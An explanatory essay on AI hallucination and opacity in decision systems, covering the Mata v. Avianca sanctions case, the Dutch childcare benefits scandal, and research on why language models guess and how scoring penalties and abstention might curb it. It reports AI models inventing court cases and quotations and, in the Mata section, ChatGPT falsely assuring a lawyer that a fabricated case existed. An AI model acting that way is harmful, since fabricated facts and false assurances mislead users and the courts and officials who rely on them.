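# Hallucination, opacity and safety by design in AI decision systems

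## How invented facts and hidden reasons undermine trust in automated decisions

A decision system consists of software whose output settles or strongly shapes a decision about a person or an operation, and the people and rules around that software. Tax offices use such systems to select benefit claims for inspection, banks use them to grant or refuse credit, and lawyers increasingly use them to research and draft court filings. The definition includes people and rules because the same program can be harmless in one office and ruinous in another. A score that only sets the order in which a caseworker reads files has far less effect than the same score used to stop payments automatically.

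Hallucination and opacity make AI decision systems hard to trust. Hallucination means that a system confidently states something false, as some of them do. Opacity means that nobody can readily work out why a system gave the answer it did, which is often the case. These problems are separate, and plenty of software has only one.

### Scores and sentences

The older kind of decision system is the statistical risk score. A developer collects past cases whose outcome is known, chooses some facts about each (income, missed payments, years in the same job) and fits a formula that turns those facts into a number. The simplest formula is a weighted sum, which adds points for each missed payment and subtracts points for each year of steady work. The total is then converted into a probability. Anyone can check this calculation by hand, but that isn't possible with larger versions that use hundreds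 of small decision trees or a neural network. Both versions output only a number, which may be wrong or unfair but can't contain an invented court case.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds of this. The probability of a whole answer is just the product of the steps:

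P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token of the answer, the bar means "given", and every term also depends on the user's question. Nothing in the formula stands for truth. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, its weights, so that good continuations get high probabilities, and true statements are very often good continuations, which is why these programs are useful at all. But an American legal citation has a fixed shape: the names of the parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year. Once the model has produced "925 F.3d", some page number is coming, whether or not a case sits on that page. (Why training leaves models inclined to guess at such moments is a question with its own literature.)

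Many newer systems add a search step and put the retrieved documents into the text the model continues. This helps, but the model still generates its answer one token at a time.

### Two ways for an answer to be false

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It can contradict the source the model was given or facts about the world. For example, a model summarising a payslip for a benefits office might make the first error by reporting 23 hours of work when the payslip shows 32, and the second by adding that the applicant's employer went bankrupt last year when it did not.

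The difference matters mostly to whoever has to catch the error. An official can find the wrong hours by comparing the summary with the payslip, but checking the bankruptcy requires a register outside the file. An answer can also match the file and still be false, as when a summary accurately repeats what a forged payslip says.

Retrieval does not eliminate either kind of hallucination. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with a retrieval step hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now some generations old, so the finding is better evidence that hallucinations persist with retrieval than of how often today's products hallucinate.

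### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known AI hallucinations in any court arose in a lawsuit over a knee injury. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck him on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had missed the two-year limit for lawsuits under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority to argue that a bankruptcy had paused that limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, describes what they did next almost day by day.

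Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised only in state courts, and his firm's database subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a sort of super search engine. He first asked for an argument and got general statements with no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot generated descriptions of decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years who could, signed the filing on 1 March 2023 after reading it for flow and grammar.

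Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April the plaintiff's lawyers filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated.

One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", has a docket number, the names of three real appeals judges and a proper-looking citation. The docket number belongs to a different case, and the citation leads to a decision by a different court. The text starts as a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board in Bangkok because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis gibberish. The text also cites other decisions, some invented and some real. It offers *In re Rimstat* as authority on bankruptcy, but that real decision is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct.

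Schwartz had looked for the full text of Varghese but could not find it. He asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. ChatGPT's reply was that the case "does indeed exist" and was in the big commercial legal databases.

Judge Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, though he did not object to AI tools as such. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth in March, when their opponents first raised the problem. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. Mata's claim failed because it was filed too late.

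### Counting the filings since

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started that database in the spring of 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI and Charlotin made a judgment call. *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025) put the total at 99 in May 2025. A year later it was 1,455. The latest count, reported on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), is 2,334 cases. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), from the same month.

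The total can only rise, so the quarterly figures are more informative, and they are falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to the time of her article. At that pace the fourth quarter would end near 200. Some decisions presumably reach the database late, so the real figure will probably be higher, but a decline still looks likely. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a UA.News article citing the journal *Nature*, describes an analysis that also found improvement. Researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 with prompts that had exposed 50 known quirks of language models. The newest models almost never invented an academic reference. The analysis is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

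The database doesn't measure the error rate. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons the true number must be larger: many hallucinations escape notice, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings never reach the databases researchers search. But Charlotin thinks the number is not that large, all things considered. Both can be true, because courts handle an enormous number of filings, and 2,334 is small by comparison however one corrects it.

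An invented case is about the easiest legal error to detect, since anyone can look it up. Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models, when writing briefs, sometimes conceded points their client had no need to give up or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. These errors are harder to spot because the cases are real and the prose looks ordinary. The falling count of fake citations is therefore decent evidence that fewer of them reach the courts, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of error.

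### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who must rely on it or answer for it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) stress that opacity depends on the user as well as the machine. They build on the work of the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016.

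Secrecy is the plainest cause of opacity. A company guards its formula as a trade secret, or an agency withholds its criteria so that fraudsters can't dodge them, though the system itself may be quite simple. Lack of expertise is another cause, because the caseworker, the claimant and the judge can't read code or statistics, even when the documentation is available. Scale is a third, since even a specialist with full access cannot trace a decision through billions of weights. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. They also think large models are opaque in principle as well as in practice, because training sets the weights and no person decided what each one should mean.

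Opacity can come from secrecy, a lack of expertise or the scale of a system, and each source needs a different remedy. People who argue about "black boxes" often misunderstand each other for that reason. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of expertise. Neither does much about scale, because someone who obtains every weight of a large language model still doesn't know why it recommended refusing a particular claim.

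### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Opacity can do damage even when a system invents no facts. The standard example is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as fraudsters or forced them to repay far more than their mistakes warranted.

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance, based on parents' own estimates, and settled the account later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, to score each new application. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. For part of the time the model was in use, its inputs included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

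According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair, *Xenophobic Machines*, the official who received a high-scoring file was not told why the score was high. The official had to look for something wrong in a file that a computer had already marked as suspicious, without knowing what to look for. Parents knew even less. They received demands for more documents, often without being told which document was missing or what the authority suspected. Some who asked for their own files got pages that officials had blacked out almost entirely, so any right to an explanation they had on paper was of little use.

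Much of this opacity was what Burrell calls secrecy, and some was a lack of expertise. The authority could have told its own staff and the parents much more than it did.

The algorithm was only part of the problem. An inspection could become a catastrophe because the authority read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs had no right to any of the benefit for that year. A gap of a few hundred euros could therefore lead to a demand for the whole sum, and over several years that could come to tens of thousands. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, often on thin grounds, which shut them out of ordinary payment plans.

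Some cases did not start with the model. In one investigation, officials stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament as lawmaker, and the courts in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned the following month.

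Nobody can say exactly how much of the harm came from the software, but the model helped determine which parents were investigated, while law and administration mostly determined how much they lost. Under the same all-or-nothing repayment rule, parents whom officials picked by tip-off or at random would have lost just as much. If parents had been required to repay only the amount in dispute, the model would still have led to inspections of the wrong families, and of foreigners more often than others. That is a real wrong, but far fewer of those families would have lost their homes over it. The all-or-nothing rule was also transparent, in the sense that any lawyer could state it in a sentence, so making a decision system easy to follow is not enough to make it just.

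### Trust and trustworthiness

LoDuca trusted Schwartz, and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, both with little evidence to justify it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whatever would justify that willingness: a record of right answers on this sort of task, or a check that would catch the wrong ones. Either can exist without the other, and it's easy to raise trust without improving trustworthiness, for example with a friendly interface.

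MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust* describes an experiment in which a robot led people away from the exit while there was smoke in the building. The participants followed it even though they could see the smoke and the exit signs and had already seen the robot misbehave. According to the researcher, people over-trust technology because they believe it works most of the time.

The Scientific American essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* bases trust on social norms and basic predictability, and expresses doubt that designers typically build AI with either. A colleague who is bluffing about a case tends to hesitate or has a reputation for bluffing, but a language model's prose reads just as smoothly when the case is invented. Users get used to a system that is mostly right, and they lose the usual cues that it might be wrong.

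### Why the two properties are worse together

At the same error rate, mistakes take far more work to correct when there are no cues to identify them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and each file takes twenty minutes to review. If something marks the wrong decisions, a reviewer can check those 30 files in ten hours. If nothing marks them, the office must either check all 1,000 files, which takes 333 hours, more than thirty times as long, or accept the 30 errors.

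Sampling doesn't solve this problem. A random check of 100 files will find about three errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. That may be enough for a manager who wants to know whether the system is good enough overall, but it doesn't help the other 27 people whose files contain errors the check missed.

Opacity makes it harder to see that errors share a cause. Suppose all 30 errors occur because the model misreads one employer's payslips. If reviewers can trace how the system got from input to output, they can follow the first error they find back to the payslip and then find the other 29. Without that trace, they correct one odd result as if it were an isolated accident and move on.

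Hallucination makes it unreliable to ask an opaque AI system for its reasons. A risk score comes with no reasons, and the Dutch official at least knew that he had none. A language model will give fluent reasons on request, but it generates them by the same token-by-token process as the answer itself. Schwartz relied on this process when he asked whether Varghese was a real case. A Louisiana lawyer made a similar request in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), his law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

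Keeping a person in charge of the final decision helps only if that person has independent evidence to check. Wood and Rebera give the example of a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. The operator watches the video, sees no weapon and overrules the machine, and the video lets him do this without understanding how the system works. Oversight can fail, they write, because the human may understand the system poorly, be unable to monitor every step, be far too slow (nobody can step into a high-frequency trade), or simply defer to the machine. They propose relying on trained practical judgment to make up for these limits. Judgment surely helps, but the Dutch official with a bare score and a thick file would have had little to base it on.

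Invented facts are much easier to catch when an independent check is easy to run. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports an audit in *The Lancet* of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The auditors looked for each title in four large databases and flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, about one in 24,000. No human reader would find those by hand, and at the time of the audit publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Software can find them by looking up each title, but decisions on benefit claims can't be checked this way because no catalogue lists the right answers.

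### The complaint, and what people propose

A stronger, popular version of the argument treats hallucination and opacity as a bar to using AI in regulated work. TechRadar's *I’m an AI engineer but I don’t trust artificial intelligence yet* argues that hallucinations are inherent to language models, that the models are black boxes, and that these are major barriers in fields such as law and healthcare. The article proposes "neurosymbolic" AI, which couples a language model with explicit logical rules. Its author is vice-president of engineering at UnlikelyAI, which develops neurosymbolic AI, so his employer stands to benefit from the diagnosis, though that doesn't make it false. The article dates from 2025, after OpenAI launched its o3 model, and its claim that current models had hit an insurmountable wall now looks wrong.

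The complaint is also wrong about what regulated professions do. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The barrier hasn't stopped most of them, so the better question is whether their reliance on AI is justified, and what would make it so.

Experts disagree about how to address these problems. Some researchers think models hallucinate because training and testing reward lucky guesses over admissions of ignorance, and that developers should change the rewards. Others think a model will never detect all of its own errors, and want each answer to include an estimate of its uncertainty. For serious decisions, critics of opacity would replace black boxes with models simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. Their opponents would keep an opaque model wherever it performs better, provided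 it passes rigorous testing, as a new drug must. Safety engineers would start with the harms the whole system could do, and design its rules, software and staffing on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong.

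## The view that models hallucinate because training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that incentives are to blame for hallucination. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, worked at Georgia Tech.

Their account follows the two stages in which developers build a chatbot. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, using worked examples, human ratings and rewards for good answers. The authors prove that a pretrained model will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. They then argue, without a proof, that post-training fails to remove these falsehoods because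 developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Sorting true statements from false ones

In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, the task is to mark short statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements come from the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, and half are plausible falsehoods drawn at random. This is an ordinary classification problem, like telling photos of cats from photos of dogs, and statisticians have decades of results on when classifiers fail. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model is already a classifier of this kind, so those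 results apply to it. Where valid and invalid statements cannot be reliably told apart, the model must also produce errors when it generates text.

Write E for the set of plausible falsehoods, V for the set of valid statements, and |E| and |V| for the number of each. A base model gives every statement a probability, so it can sort the pile with no extra training: mark a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Call the share of the pile that this method gets wrong err_iiv, and the share of the model's own output that is false err. Then:

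err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because falsehoods make up half the pile. The |E| falsehoods are equally common, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. One possible mistake is to accept a falsehood as valid. This happens only if the model would write that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice its share of the pile.

The other possible mistake is to reject a truth. Truths make up the other half of the statements, so the share of genuine text to which the model gives a low probability is twice the rate of this mistake. A model that imitates its training text well puts about the same share of its own writing in this low-probability region. At most |V| valid statements fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can't account for much of that writing, and falsehoods must make up the rest.

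The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For a true-or-false question, the term equals 1 and the bound is useless, so the paper includes a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The term δ is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output that does. The authors treat it as a measure of calibration, though it is much weaker than the usual kind, which compares stated confidence with the share of right answers at every level. They expect δ to be small after pretraining, because pretraining minimises a loss that grows whenever the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by a single constant would reduce the loss, so the training would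 be incomplete.

A single unknown birthday illustrates the bound. If we ignore "I don't know" for now, a model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. It is right about all the falsehoods but wrong about the one truth, which makes up half the pile, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero. The bound then requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

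A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything. It then never errs, but its output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the formula no longer guarantees anything. Pretraining strongly discourages models from answering this way.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the sorter fails on them. Sorting can also fail because the model is badly suited to the task. The paper's example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it saw only "out of", so it had to get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3, which reads tokens rather than letters, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1,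 which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted one.

### Facts that appear only once

Predictions of how many birthdays a base model will get wrong rely on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. Turing's method puts the chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught before at 20%, because those 20 butterflies make up 20% of her catch.

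Kalai and Vempala applied this to language models in 2024, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their version had no questions in it, only statements, and no way for the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues derive the result again from the Is-It-Valid bound and add both. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so that no answer gives a clue to any other. Let N be the number of training examples, and sr the share of them whose question gets an answer exactly once in the whole training set. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

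err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Models may have memorised every fact they saw only once and still hallucinate. The paper describes a learner that remembers every fact it has seen, yet errs at nearly the same rate. Its errors are about people whose birthdays never appeared in training. As with the butterflies, the share of birthdays that appeared only once estimates how often a question will be about such a person.

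The 20% figure also depends on having a great deal of data. With a million training examples and δ at zero, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 18%.

Clean data doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already assumes it. A newspaper with perfectly accurate obituaries still doesn't print the birthdays of people it never mentions. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, and the theorem holds however much of it is added. People who write "I don't know" are reporting gaps in their own knowledge. A model that imitates them learns how often people say it about a given question, but doesn't learn from this what its own training text left out.

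Invented citations fit this theorem badly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, published in *Nature* in April 2026, acknowledges this. Authors, libraries and other papers all mention a publication, so few publications should appear only once in the training data, yet made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations. The paper suggests that a neural network is a poor way to store titles and that a database would do better. That may well be right, but it is the same explanation the paper gives for letter counting, and the theorem about one-off facts did not predict it. The recent fall in invented academic references does fit the storage explanation, because improving a model can help it store titles that appear many times in its training data, though it can't supply a birthday that never appears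 there.

### What a right-or-wrong test pays for

Nobody in this debate denies that post-training reduces hallucination, but they disagree about why it doesn't eliminate it. Under ordinary scoring, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including abstaining, earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

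Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring is in ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They took the benchmarks from leaderboards consulted in June 2025. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may receive a little credit.

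Ten is a small sample, and several of these tests have little to do with recalling facts. SWE-bench tests software repair, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Still, nine out of ten is strong evidence that the incentive exists. How much hallucination it causes is much less clear. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The effect has to pass through developers, who choose data, training methods and final versions partly based on the scores. That is plausible, but neither version of the paper reports an experiment that trains otherwise identical models under different scoring and compares them.

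SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, hard enough that models fail many of them. In September 2025 OpenAI compared its new gpt-5-thinking-mini with its older o4-mini on this test. The new model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older one got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

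The *Nature* version reran the comparison and added a prompt that told both models never to abstain. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini barely changed, at 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from its willingness to guess. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, which means it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

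### The proposed scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and to tell the model about it. Each question would come with a threshold t and a notice: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects this from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Take a model that is 60% sure. Ordinary scoring is the case t = 0, where a guess is worth plus 0.6. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the same guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or minus 0.6, so the model does better to abstain. (The 2025 text misprints this penalty as 2.)

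The table gives the value of that guess at four thresholds and rescores the two OpenAI models' 2025 SimpleQA results. Neither model was told of any penalty when it answered, so the last two columns only show how the grading would change the ranking.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected points for an answer at 60% | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
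|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +22 | +24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −212 | −651 |

Penalties for wrong answers are old. Indian entrance exams use them, and the American SAT used to. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the mathematics of when a classifier should decline to answer. The authors claim that two details are new. First, the model receives the penalty before it answers, so it can guess less often when the penalty is higher. Second, the penalty is added to the tests that developers already compete on, because the many tests that reward guessing can easily outweigh a separate hallucination test.

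The *Nature* version instead gives credit of t for abstaining and 0 for an error. The best decision is the same: at t = 0.75, a guess with an expected score of 0.6 scores less than an abstention, which earns 0.75. The authors tested this scoring on four models that were at or near the frontier when chosen: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They paired it with a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

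With no stated scoring rule, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. A developer judging it by leaderboard accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

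### Who has adopted penalties

The *Nature* version cites one developer, Anthropic, that has adopted a penalty for wrong answers. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The *Nature* version calls this arguably better than the usual threshold of zero, though not right for every use, and suggests adding the rule to the prompts as well. A model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it never sees, although the penalty can still change which model a developer prefers.

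The authors mainly hoped that the headline tests would adopt the rule, but the article offers no example of a change among the ten benchmarks in the original survey. Researchers have taken up the rule more readily. Two papers from October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), use versions of it to train models as well as to score them.

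### Base models and finished products

Both theorems concern base models, and hardly anyone would use a base model to decide a benefit claim. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. By their formula, a model that never errs must have a large δ, so post-training has to undo some of the match with the training text that pretraining produced. Other researchers have published impossibility proofs that are not limited to base models.

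The concession weakens the theory, because the theorems explain where hallucinations start but not why they survive post-training and appear in a finished product. Only the argument from incentives addresses that, so the mathematics supports the less disputed half of the theory. Adding a search engine doesn't fix the scoring either, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

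### What users want

Perhaps developers train models to answer confidently because customers like confident answers, in which case better benchmarks would change little. WildBench, a benchmark that uses real conversations with users, gives this idea slight support. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations, so a partly false answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know". But these instructions are for an AI grader, and no user voted on them, so they are weak evidence about what people prefer.

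OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They don't specify the size of these gaps, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers. A chatbot that declined half of all trivia questions would irritate a lot of people. A benefits office is in a better position to choose a threshold, because it can estimate how much harm its errors do. If a false statement in a file does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. Ordinary users rarely state a threshold, as the *Nature* version acknowledges.

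### Whether models follow a stated rule

The proposal assumes that a model that reads the rule will act on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right. A model could also know its chances and ignore the threshold.

In the November 2026 preprint *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the independent researcher Moon tries to separate these failures. Moon tested four families of small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion weights) at three stages of post-training each. The 12 versions answered 1,000 short factual questions under the *Nature* wording of the rule. On 500 of these questions, Moon varied the threshold and the format instructions separately.

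At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than a policy of always abstaining. Moon then added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. Changing the threshold had much less effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make a model more cautious, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

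Some of the models' choices were inconsistent with any fixed set of beliefs. A model that declines a question at a lower threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, but this happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in one version. Moon also supplied the missing information by telling the models the probability that their answer was correct, then asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, they averaged 0.037. Even a fairly gradual response to the threshold would have scored about 0.2.

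These are small models, and the result may not carry over to the strongest ones. The four frontier models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, although all four remained badly overconfident. Moon tested eight other open models, with up to 32 billion weights, and found that their behavior changed little more. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two of the eight, applied a probability when the prompt supplied one but hardly changed their decisions about their own answers.

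Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) changed only the size of the penalty in the prompt, and Moon reports that the abstention rate stayed nearly constant. *I-CALM* (2026) offered 0.4 points for "I don't know" and minus 1 for an error, which makes 70% confidence the break-even point for answering. According to Moon, its models were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty. A high abstention rate may therefore show only that the prompt mentioned abstaining, so a benchmark that adopts the rule should report whether abstention rises with the threshold.

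Training might work where instructions fail. Kalai and colleagues expected that a single model could be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* tries to train such a model and reports two explanations others gave for their trouble doing so. One group blamed noise from mixing many thresholds in training, and another argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle them all.

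Moon trained OLMo 3 with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, even though it should answer more questions at a lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more at lower ones. In both versions, asking for a reply of only a few words removed the caution, and the model went back to answering about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

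Moon had more success when software, rather than the model, decided whether to give an answer. The model always answers, a second prompt asks it whether that answer is correct, and the software converts the reply into a probability and releases the answer only if the probability is above t. Averaged over the 12 versions, this filter let through 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and at 0.5 it clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But the conversion has to be fitted on questions with known answers that resemble the questions the system will receive. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the filter at 0.75 did worse than never answering. An office that wanted such a filter would have to build it from its own past cases, with the right answers already established.

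## The view that models cannot recognise all their errors and should state their doubt

A penalty for wrong answers encourages a model to decline the questions it would get wrong, but it doesn't identify those questions. Some researchers claim to have proved mathematically that every model will make errors and fail to catch some of them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, rely more on measurements and conclude that a model should keep answering and word each answer to match its doubt.

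### Proofs that every model errs somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text and always returns another. They assume that every question has exactly one right answer, which some other program, f, could compute. The model may train on any number of f's answers. It counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, its answer to at least one question differs from f's. This definition is broader than the usual one, since it covers any wrong answer, however the model phrases it.

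Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They construct a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. Each cell contains the model's answer to the question. They then define f, which gives the right answers, so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once. They can also define f so that the right answer to each question i differs from the answers of all the first i models, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. The table can hold any collection of models that a program can list, including all existing ones.

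The proof is valid, but its right answers are constructed only to contradict the models. Facts such as the capital of France or the income limit for a benefit are not constructed that way. No model can match every conceivable f, but neither can a pocket calculator, which still adds up a column of figures without error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. Most of the errors that matter to an office occur on such problems.

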